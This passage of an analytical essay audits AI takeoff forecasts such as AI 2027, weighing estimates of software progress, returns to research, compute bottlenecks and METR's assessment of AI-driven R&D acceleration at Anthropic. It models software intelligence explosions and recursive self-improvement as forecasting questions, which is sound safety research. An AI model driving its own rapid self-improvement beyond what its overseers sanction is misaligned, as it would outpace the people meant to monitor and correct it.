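The correction in the example is small partly because Davidson chose 2.5×10²⁵ for the last step, though that choice isn't unreasonable. If the advantage of a year's new methods over the previous year's grew as steeply with scale as the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, reducing the new run to a third of its size would lower the gain from 3.3× to about 2.2×. Most years bring no improvement comparable to the transformer, so the true correction could well be smaller.

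The argument's weaker point is its assumption about what companies measure. Davidson is guessing that they calculate their gains this way, every few months, and that rumors of "10x/year" come from such calculations. No company has published its calculations, and he asks companies to release the data needed to check. Outsiders have to work with estimates such as the 2024 one, which covers eleven years and includes the switch to transformers. His reply doesn't answer the objection for a scenario that takes its software rate from such a study.

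The future could also differ from the past in ways that correcting old data would not capture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as established, a stronger claim than the small experiments justify, but plausibly suggests that companies may have developed methods that favor large runs because they expected their runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of the runs they have, as many academic groups already do. Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, which researchers would not have had time to explore when compute stopped growing. It concludes that scale dependence could raise or lower an estimate of progress at fixed compute.

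### Gains from data

Training compute has not grown much over the past year, according to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, yet models have continued to improve. Older methods whose advantage grows with scale therefore can't explain much of the improvement. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, thinks better data is the more likely cause, though he notes that better data could itself make the scaling line steeper.

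Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this more directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12× efficiency gain over the period, and better model recipes for 3.7×. The gains were mostly independent, so newer data helped old recipes too.

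If most progress comes from data, a company might keep improving its models without larger training runs. But the gain from data can also depend on scale, in the opposite direction, shrinking as training runs grow. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, while large ones can learn from lower-quality text and may do worse if strict filtering leaves too little training data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets and hurt at large ones. In that case *f* falls as *C* grows, and experiments like Patel and Han's would overstate the benefit of better filtering for the largest models.

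Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data has been the main source of gains, but that algorithms have contributed more recently through new attention designs, a new optimizer called Muon and reinforcement learning. He points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because models had become good enough to earn rewards. Companies that now gain from reinforcement learning without larger training runs may therefore be benefiting from the scaling they did earlier.

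Patel and Han's experiment is also one of the few direct measurements of progress at fixed compute. With both data and recipes updated, efficiency improved 1.57× a year, or about 4× over three years, compared with 27× at the usual 3× a year. Patel and Han used no synthetic data, expert-written text or post-training, and they expect that some methods would have helped more in larger runs. A leading company could therefore probably do better than 1.57× a year with fixed compute, but a scenario that assumes 10× needs evidence that these omitted sources account for the difference.

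## Whether AI research can speed up with a fixed stock of chips

The measured rates of software progress come from years when people did the research. In the takeoff scenarios of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, AIs do the research, and each efficiency gain lets the same chips run more AIs. If the additional AIs help find each gain faster than the one before, progress accelerates without new hardware, a process called a software intelligence explosion. Whether one can happen depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on how much of the research consists of experiments, which also need chips.

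### The feedback loop

Most models of this loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is software efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises.
- *E* is research effort, such as the number of people working on better software.
- λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work.
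- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- *k* is a constant.

Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *k* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β). With a fixed human staff, effort *E* stays the same and growth slows as *A* rises. Companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring. If effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to software research.

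Once AIs do the research, a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β (*r* above 1) and falls if λ is smaller (*r* below 1). Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a month. If β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

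| Efficiency gain | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× (10 doublings) | 5.8 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1,000,000× (20 doublings) | 7.2 months | 20 months | 101 months |

With an *r* of 0.75, efficiency doesn't explode, but it still improves a thousandfold in less than two years because the first doubling was so fast. A scenario can therefore include a year of dramatic progress even if *r* is below 1, as long as the AIs start with a large speedup. Whether *r* is above 1 matters more for what happens afterward.

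With an *r* of 1.5, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight months. Nobody expects this to happen, since software presumably has limits. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) gives another reason to doubt it. The equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to find the next, but an AI has to spend time building its successor first. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks toward zero. If every round included a training run of several months, progress could still be very fast, but it would not follow the equation.

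### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses such estimates to argue that an explosion is plausible even if hardware stays constant. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modeled how fast such an explosion would be in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares his estimate with theirs and with those of Ege Erdil and colleagues and of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

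| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

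Most of the central estimates are above 1, but not by much, and most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also depend on judgment. Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because better training also makes AIs more capable, and they consider a more capable researcher worth more than an additional one.
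- They raise it to 4 for improvements after pre-training.
- They lower it to 3, because researchers in the past had a growing supply of compute for experiments.
- They lower it to 1.7, because some past gains came from finding methods suited to ever larger hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse as software improves.

Removing either of the two increases would lower the result from 1.2 to below 1, and removing any one of the three reductions would raise it to about 1.6 or more. The adjustments are reasonable, but nobody has measured most of them for language models, so the evidence doesn't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

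### Experiments as a second input

The estimates usually count people, but AI companies were also buying more chips for experiments during the same years. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to the growing staff may have come from those chips. A fuller model makes research effort a combination of labor, *L*, and experiment compute, *K*:

*E* = *L*^α × *K*^(1−α)

The weight α represents the importance of labor. If AIs supply the labor and *K* is fixed, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if *r* = αλ/β is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give *r* = 1.2. If research needed no experiments, α would be 1, and the same λ and β would give *r* = 2.4.

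Whitfill and colleagues take the other extreme, where α is zero. They forecast METR's time horizons with a model in which experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute, so a company that stops adding chips gradually stops improving its software. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. They acknowledge that their assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the forecast can't serve as evidence against one.

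Both versions leave out the possibility that the importance of labor changes when it becomes abundant. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. A bus company needs a driver for every bus, so hiring more drivers without buying buses adds no service, and the elasticity is zero. A builder can dig a trench with either an excavator or many people with shovels, so the elasticity is high.

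The formula above has an elasticity of exactly 1, so more labor always helps, though less and less. If the elasticity is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and there is a ceiling on how fast research can go with a fixed number of chips. The usual formula, with equal weights for the two inputs, is

pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

*K*, *L* and the pace are all 1 today. If ρ is negative, then as labor grows without limit, *L*^ρ shrinks toward zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The table includes the ceilings that Tom Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

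| Elasticity | ρ | Fastest possible pace with today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | about 100× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000× |
| 1 | 0 | no ceiling |

The first row is the limit that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a team spends five days of a ten-day research cycle writing code and the other five waiting for an experiment to finish. If AIs write the code 30 times faster, the cycle takes 5.2 days and research goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if they write it instantly, the cycle still takes five days, so the pace at most doubles. Starting many experiments at once doesn't help if the chips are already busy.

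The ceiling rises from 6× to about 1,000× as the elasticity increases from 0.71 to 0.91. Economists would normally be happy to know an elasticity to within 0.2, but that is far too imprecise for this question.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithmic efficiency more than tenfold. An Epoch AI post that Davidson quotes makes a similar argument from US manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital. According to the post, an elasticity this low would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

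Davidson isn't sure how the post arrived at that claim, since an elasticity of 0.7 limits the pace of research to about 6× today's but doesn't directly limit the total efficiency gain, which depends on β. With unlimited labor, research would start at 6× today's pace and slow as ideas got harder to find, returning to today's pace once efficiency had grown by a factor of 6^(1/β). If β is 1, this is a gain of 6×, which would fit the post's claim. With Davidson and Houlden's β of 0.25, it is about 1,300×, so a limit on speed can rule out a very fast takeoff but still allow a large one.

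### What four laboratories bought

Elasticities from factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first estimate for AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their average pay, the amount of research compute and its rental price.

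The method relies on how companies respond to price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company raises its compute per employee by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute, it can evidently replace researchers with compute, and the elasticity is above 1. An increase of less than 1% means the elasticity is below 1.

The companies greatly increased compute per employee, and the resulting estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor and compute would be good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not limit how fast research could go. An intelligence explosion would then only require *r* to be above 1.

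Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's best model because some ideas can only be shown to work at that scale. For this version, they divided research compute by the compute of a leading training run. Such runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the elasticity in the example of the buses and drivers.

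In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion with an elasticity below 1 is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always one third of the compute used for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they apply it to every company and year. Epoch AI found that final training runs were only a small share of research and development spending at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. This suggests that the ratio is far too low, at least for recent years.

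The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second estimate most. It implies that the number of leading-scale experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (an *R*² of 0.98) is weak evidence for complements. Whitfill and Wu themselves warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

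The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, while the first estimate is above it. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300×. That would hardly constrain the first months of an explosion, but it would rule out the 2,000× at the end of *AI 2027*.

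### The case for a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably higher for AI research than for manufacturing, partly because economists estimate it from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. A software intelligence explosion would raise labor by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize their work around whichever input is abundant, which fast AIs could do in days or weeks.

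He also points out that the data cover adding more workers, while an explosion would involve smarter ones. A better researcher chooses more informative experiments, stops failing ones early and learns more from small tests. Factory work has no close equivalent. There may also be several routes to better AI, such as new data or better tools around an existing model. The company can take any route that requires few experiments, so compute is a hard limit only if it limits every route.

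His most interesting argument is that research needs experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as algorithms become more efficient. When efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given ability with the same chips. Eth and Davidson make the same point about training runs. In the equation, *K* would then grow along with *A*.

A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the best model matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Efficiency gains don't help with those, because the company uses the gains to improve its best model, and the experiments have to keep up with it. Davidson answers that if this were true, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it did. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world could run fewer such experiments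 each year.

This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck but a weaker one against a moderate version, because the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller experiments both grew rapidly during that decade and could have made up for the loss. The measured rates of software progress are also too uncertain to rule out a slowdown.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32× or higher. He bases this range mainly on his view of the ceiling itself. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, he finds a ceiling below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. The formula then adds little, because he has used his estimate of the ceiling to choose ρ, which determines the ceiling. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%, defining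 an explosion as an increase in effective training compute of at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware. Aschenbrenner treats a gain of this size as the expected result.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at a company. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 AIs that are as capable as the human and think 30 times as fast, while its stock of chips stays fixed. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means the combined hardware and software progress made in a year at the recent pace.

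The simulation draws its parameters at random from wide ranges. Besides *r*, the most important is the initial speedup of software progress, which ranges from 2× to 32× with a median of 8×. Davidson and Houlden used several methods to estimate this speedup. Five researchers they cite estimated how much such AIs would speed up progress overall, and their average answer translates into a 10× speedup of software. When they estimated each source of the speedup separately, the result was 28×. The formula with an elasticity of 1 gives 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious, partly because weaker AIs will already have made the easiest improvements.

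The two headline probabilities follow almost entirely from the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress in one year would require six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speedup, that speedup would have to be at least 6×. Their range for it is uniform on a logarithmic scale, which gives this a 60% chance. Ten years of progress would require a 20× speedup, which has a 17% chance. The full simulation, which includes the feedback loop and the limits of software, gives 57% and 18%.

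The feedback loop still matters in individual runs, where a high *r* makes progress much faster and a low one slows it down. But across all runs, these effects roughly cancel out in the first year. An auditor checking whether a scenario's first year is plausible should therefore focus more on the initial speedup, which comes from surveys and judgment, than on *r*.

Davidson and Houlden's 60% probability of three years of overall progress in one year also depends on their elasticity of 1. With the 0.7 from manufacturing, no amount of labor could make software progress more than about 6× faster, which is just short of what that would require. Someone who accepts Erdil and Barnett's doubts should therefore put the probability near zero.

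Ord's point about the time each loop takes matters less here. The probabilities barely change in a variant of the simulation where the company has to train each new AI from scratch and uses part of every efficiency gain to shorten the training. A year is long enough for several training runs, and the simulated progress is far from infinite. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their model gives about a 20% probability of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

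### Better AIs and more of them

All these models represent software with a single number, so in them enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of an outstanding AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

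In his model, an explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their tasks ever faster, but the remaining work still depends on people, as in the Amdahl example. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labor. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1.

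Tadepalli calculates *r* for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5×) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at leading laboratories (about 2.4×), which gives 1.07. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, with the most weight on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability fell 3.2× a year.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses METR's tasks to estimate how work is distributed between short and long tasks. If the distribution holds, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold.

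He tested how much these results depend on his inputs by drawing them at random 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His more useful finding is that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the other inputs together account for 24% and interactions between inputs account for the rest. An explosion occurs in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

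Because staff has grown about 2.4× a year, efficiency has to grow faster than that for *r* to be above 1. Other published rates give very different values of *r*, from 2.7 at Ho's best guess of 10× a year to 0.5 at the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured with fixed training compute. Neither rate fits exactly, because both concern training, while Tadepalli's model concerns how efficiently AI researchers can be run. But the comparison shows why uncertainty about past software progress makes any forecast of an explosion uncertain too.

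The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. Adding it would make explosions rarer. He also leaves out AIs with better research judgment than any human, except as a gain in efficiency, and assumes that people always keep some tasks. Removing these two restrictions would make explosions more common. The 49% is best read as a result about labor, assuming experiments never hold research back.

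### The limit inside AI 2027

*AI 2027* accounts for experiments. Dean gives them a much larger share of the leading company's compute than running the AI researchers gets. If labor could easily replace experiments, the company would do better to run more researchers.

The split also suggests how much the additional labor would speed up research. With an elasticity of 1, a company gets the most research from its chips by dividing them in proportion to the weights of labor and experiments in the formula. At the end of 2027, 6% of compute runs the researchers and 35% goes to experiments, so the weight of labor would be about 0.15. Thirty times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, supply 900 times as much labor, but at this weight they would speed up research by less than 3×. Dean didn't derive his split from such a formula, so this is only a rough estimate. But it implies that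 most of the speedup in the scenario has to come from AIs being better at research than people, with little coming from their number.

The next table shows what each of Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multipliers requires. The third column applies Amdahl's law, and the fourth uses the ceiling formula with equal weights.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Largest share of research time that AI could leave unchanged | Lowest elasticity that allows the multiplier |
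|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 0.70 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 0.82 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 0.89 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.92 |

The multiplier of 5 is barely compatible with the elasticity from manufacturing, and 25 is compatible with any value in Davidson's preferred range. The last two multipliers are compatible only with the upper part of that range. All these multipliers are defined for a fixed stock of chips, so the company's purchases of more chips during 2027 don't relax the limits.

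At the start of 2027, the company in the story has about a million H100-equivalents for experiments. Running at a third of their peak speed, they perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year. With a multiplier of 5, a year's worth of human progress takes 73 days, so the experiments behind it use about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. That is a tenth of the compute used to train Agent-2, the company's best model at the time.

By the end of the year, the company has about 5 million H100-equivalents for experiments. With a multiplier of 250, a year's worth of human progress takes a day and a half, and the experiments run in that time use about 2×10²⁶ FLOP, or about half a percent of the best model's training compute. A single test using one hundredth of that model's training compute would exceed this total.

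So the company can't be testing its ideas at anything close to full scale. Its AIs have to get 250 times as much progress out of each operation as human researchers would with the same chips. Aschenbrenner's colleagues expected to save a factor of 3 to 10 on experiments, which could justify the multiplier of 5 but is far from 250. More efficient software could supply much of the difference by reducing the compute that small experiments need, but only if those experiments reveal enough about large models, which they may not for methods that only work at scale.

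## What has been observed of AI speeding up AI research

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, so an auditor can now compare the early part of a scenario's progress multiplier with data. The published figures range from barely above 1× to 12×, mostly because some measure how much faster a company's engineers write code, others how much more research its researchers get done, and others how much faster its models improve. A large gain in coding speed usually leads to a smaller gain in how fast the models improve, because progress also depends on experiments, chips and data.

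### Code and research output

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, he found a speedup above 2× in every standard economic model he tried. For illustration, if research output rises with the amount of code to the power of one third, 8 times as much code doubles it. A line may now be worth less, however, because AI can write long-winded code and people may merge code they would not have bothered to write themselves. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

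Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much faster software developers work with AI than without it, and a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the estimate is likely too low. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure working time reliably when a developer ran several AI agents at once. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

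Outside estimates for the same period are modest. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speedup of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4× at the start of 2026 and 1.6× a few months later. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

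The 12× figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR considers the poll answers very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also runs its own surveys, but METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

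Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that in Anthropic's chart AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. An auditor can't work out from these shares how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35× as fast.

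Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up training code. The speedup they achieved rose from about 3× to about 52×. This is a large improvement in a useful skill, but a model can only make code 52 times faster if the original was very slow. A company's own training code has much less room for improvement.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on capability growth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 with access to data that outsiders normally don't see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

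The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

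*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. The estimate also depends on three internal models whose training finished between July and October. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. The internal models make that explanation much less convincing, but there are only three of them, all from one company.

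METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index favors tasks with checkable answers, on which AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

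Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued, plausibly, that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

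### What caused the acceleration

In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos's jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than replacing them, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025.

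Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. The argument is reasonable, but a breakthrough can have a lasting effect. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. It attributed that acceleration to reasoning models, a new method rather than AI doing research.

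Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a more important objection for a physical audit. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

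labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labor, and the company also doubles its research compute. Progress then doubles, but the extra labor alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46, which is less than half of the increase. Tadepalli uses this kind of accounting to put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

One could argue that AI caused the whole acceleration if the company bought the extra chips because of AI. That may be the right way to count for a forecast in which companies keep buying chips, but a progress multiplier for a fixed stock of chips has to exclude what the extra chips contributed.

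### The implied progress multiplier

METR's 1.9× includes progress from larger training runs and from causes other than AI, so it is not itself a progress multiplier. A rough conversion is possible if software supplied half of the progress before October 2025, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and if the contribution of training compute has not changed. If the old pace is 1, training compute and software each contributed 0.5. At the new pace of 1.9, training compute still contributes 0.5, so software contributes 1.4.

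If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, software would have contributed 0.68 without AI, so the multiplier is 1.4 / 0.68, or about 2.1. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's range and for an AI share of 50%, the upper limit of Tadepalli's estimate.

| Capability growth compared with the old pace | Multiplier if AI caused 80% of the increase | Multiplier if AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
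| 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.5× |
| 3× | 2.8× | 1.7× |

All of these values are below the 4× that Dean lists for early 2027 in *AI 2027*. METR's data end in October 2026, so this doesn't put the scenario behind schedule, and Zvi considers the measured speedup several months ahead of the story. The data support a multiplier of roughly 1.2 to 3. The scenario's takeoff comes from multipliers of 25 and above, which are far above any observed.

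METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

### Why Anthropic gave lower figures

Anthropic's published assessments were more cautious until November. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than 2× and was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the speedup of 2025. According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5×. Anthropic still hadn't designated any model as crossing the relevant threshold in its safety policy when it filed its prospectus in late October.

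According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company crosses the threshold when it makes as much progress in one year as it would expect to make in two without significant help from AI. Doubling its researchers' productivity isn't enough. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

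Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7×, compared with METR's 1.9×. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Estimates of AI's effect also depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and AI would have raised it by a factor of 1.6. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with a finding that AI alone has not doubled the pace.

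METR and Anthropic also interpreted the same data differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the August report imply an acceleration of 1.97×. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

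On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The November 10 decision is thus a forecast, and an auditor shouldn't count it as a second measurement of a twofold speedup. Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

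### The NanoGPT speedrun

Anyone can inspect the NanoGPT speedrun, unlike METR's study, which nobody outside Anthropic can repeat. In this public contest, volunteers use eight H100s to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The model may use about 124 million parameters for each token. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33× speedup in 82 steps.

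Training became 5× to 6× faster per year over roughly two years, without any change in hardware. The average improvement made training only about 4% faster, so the total speedup came from many small improvements.

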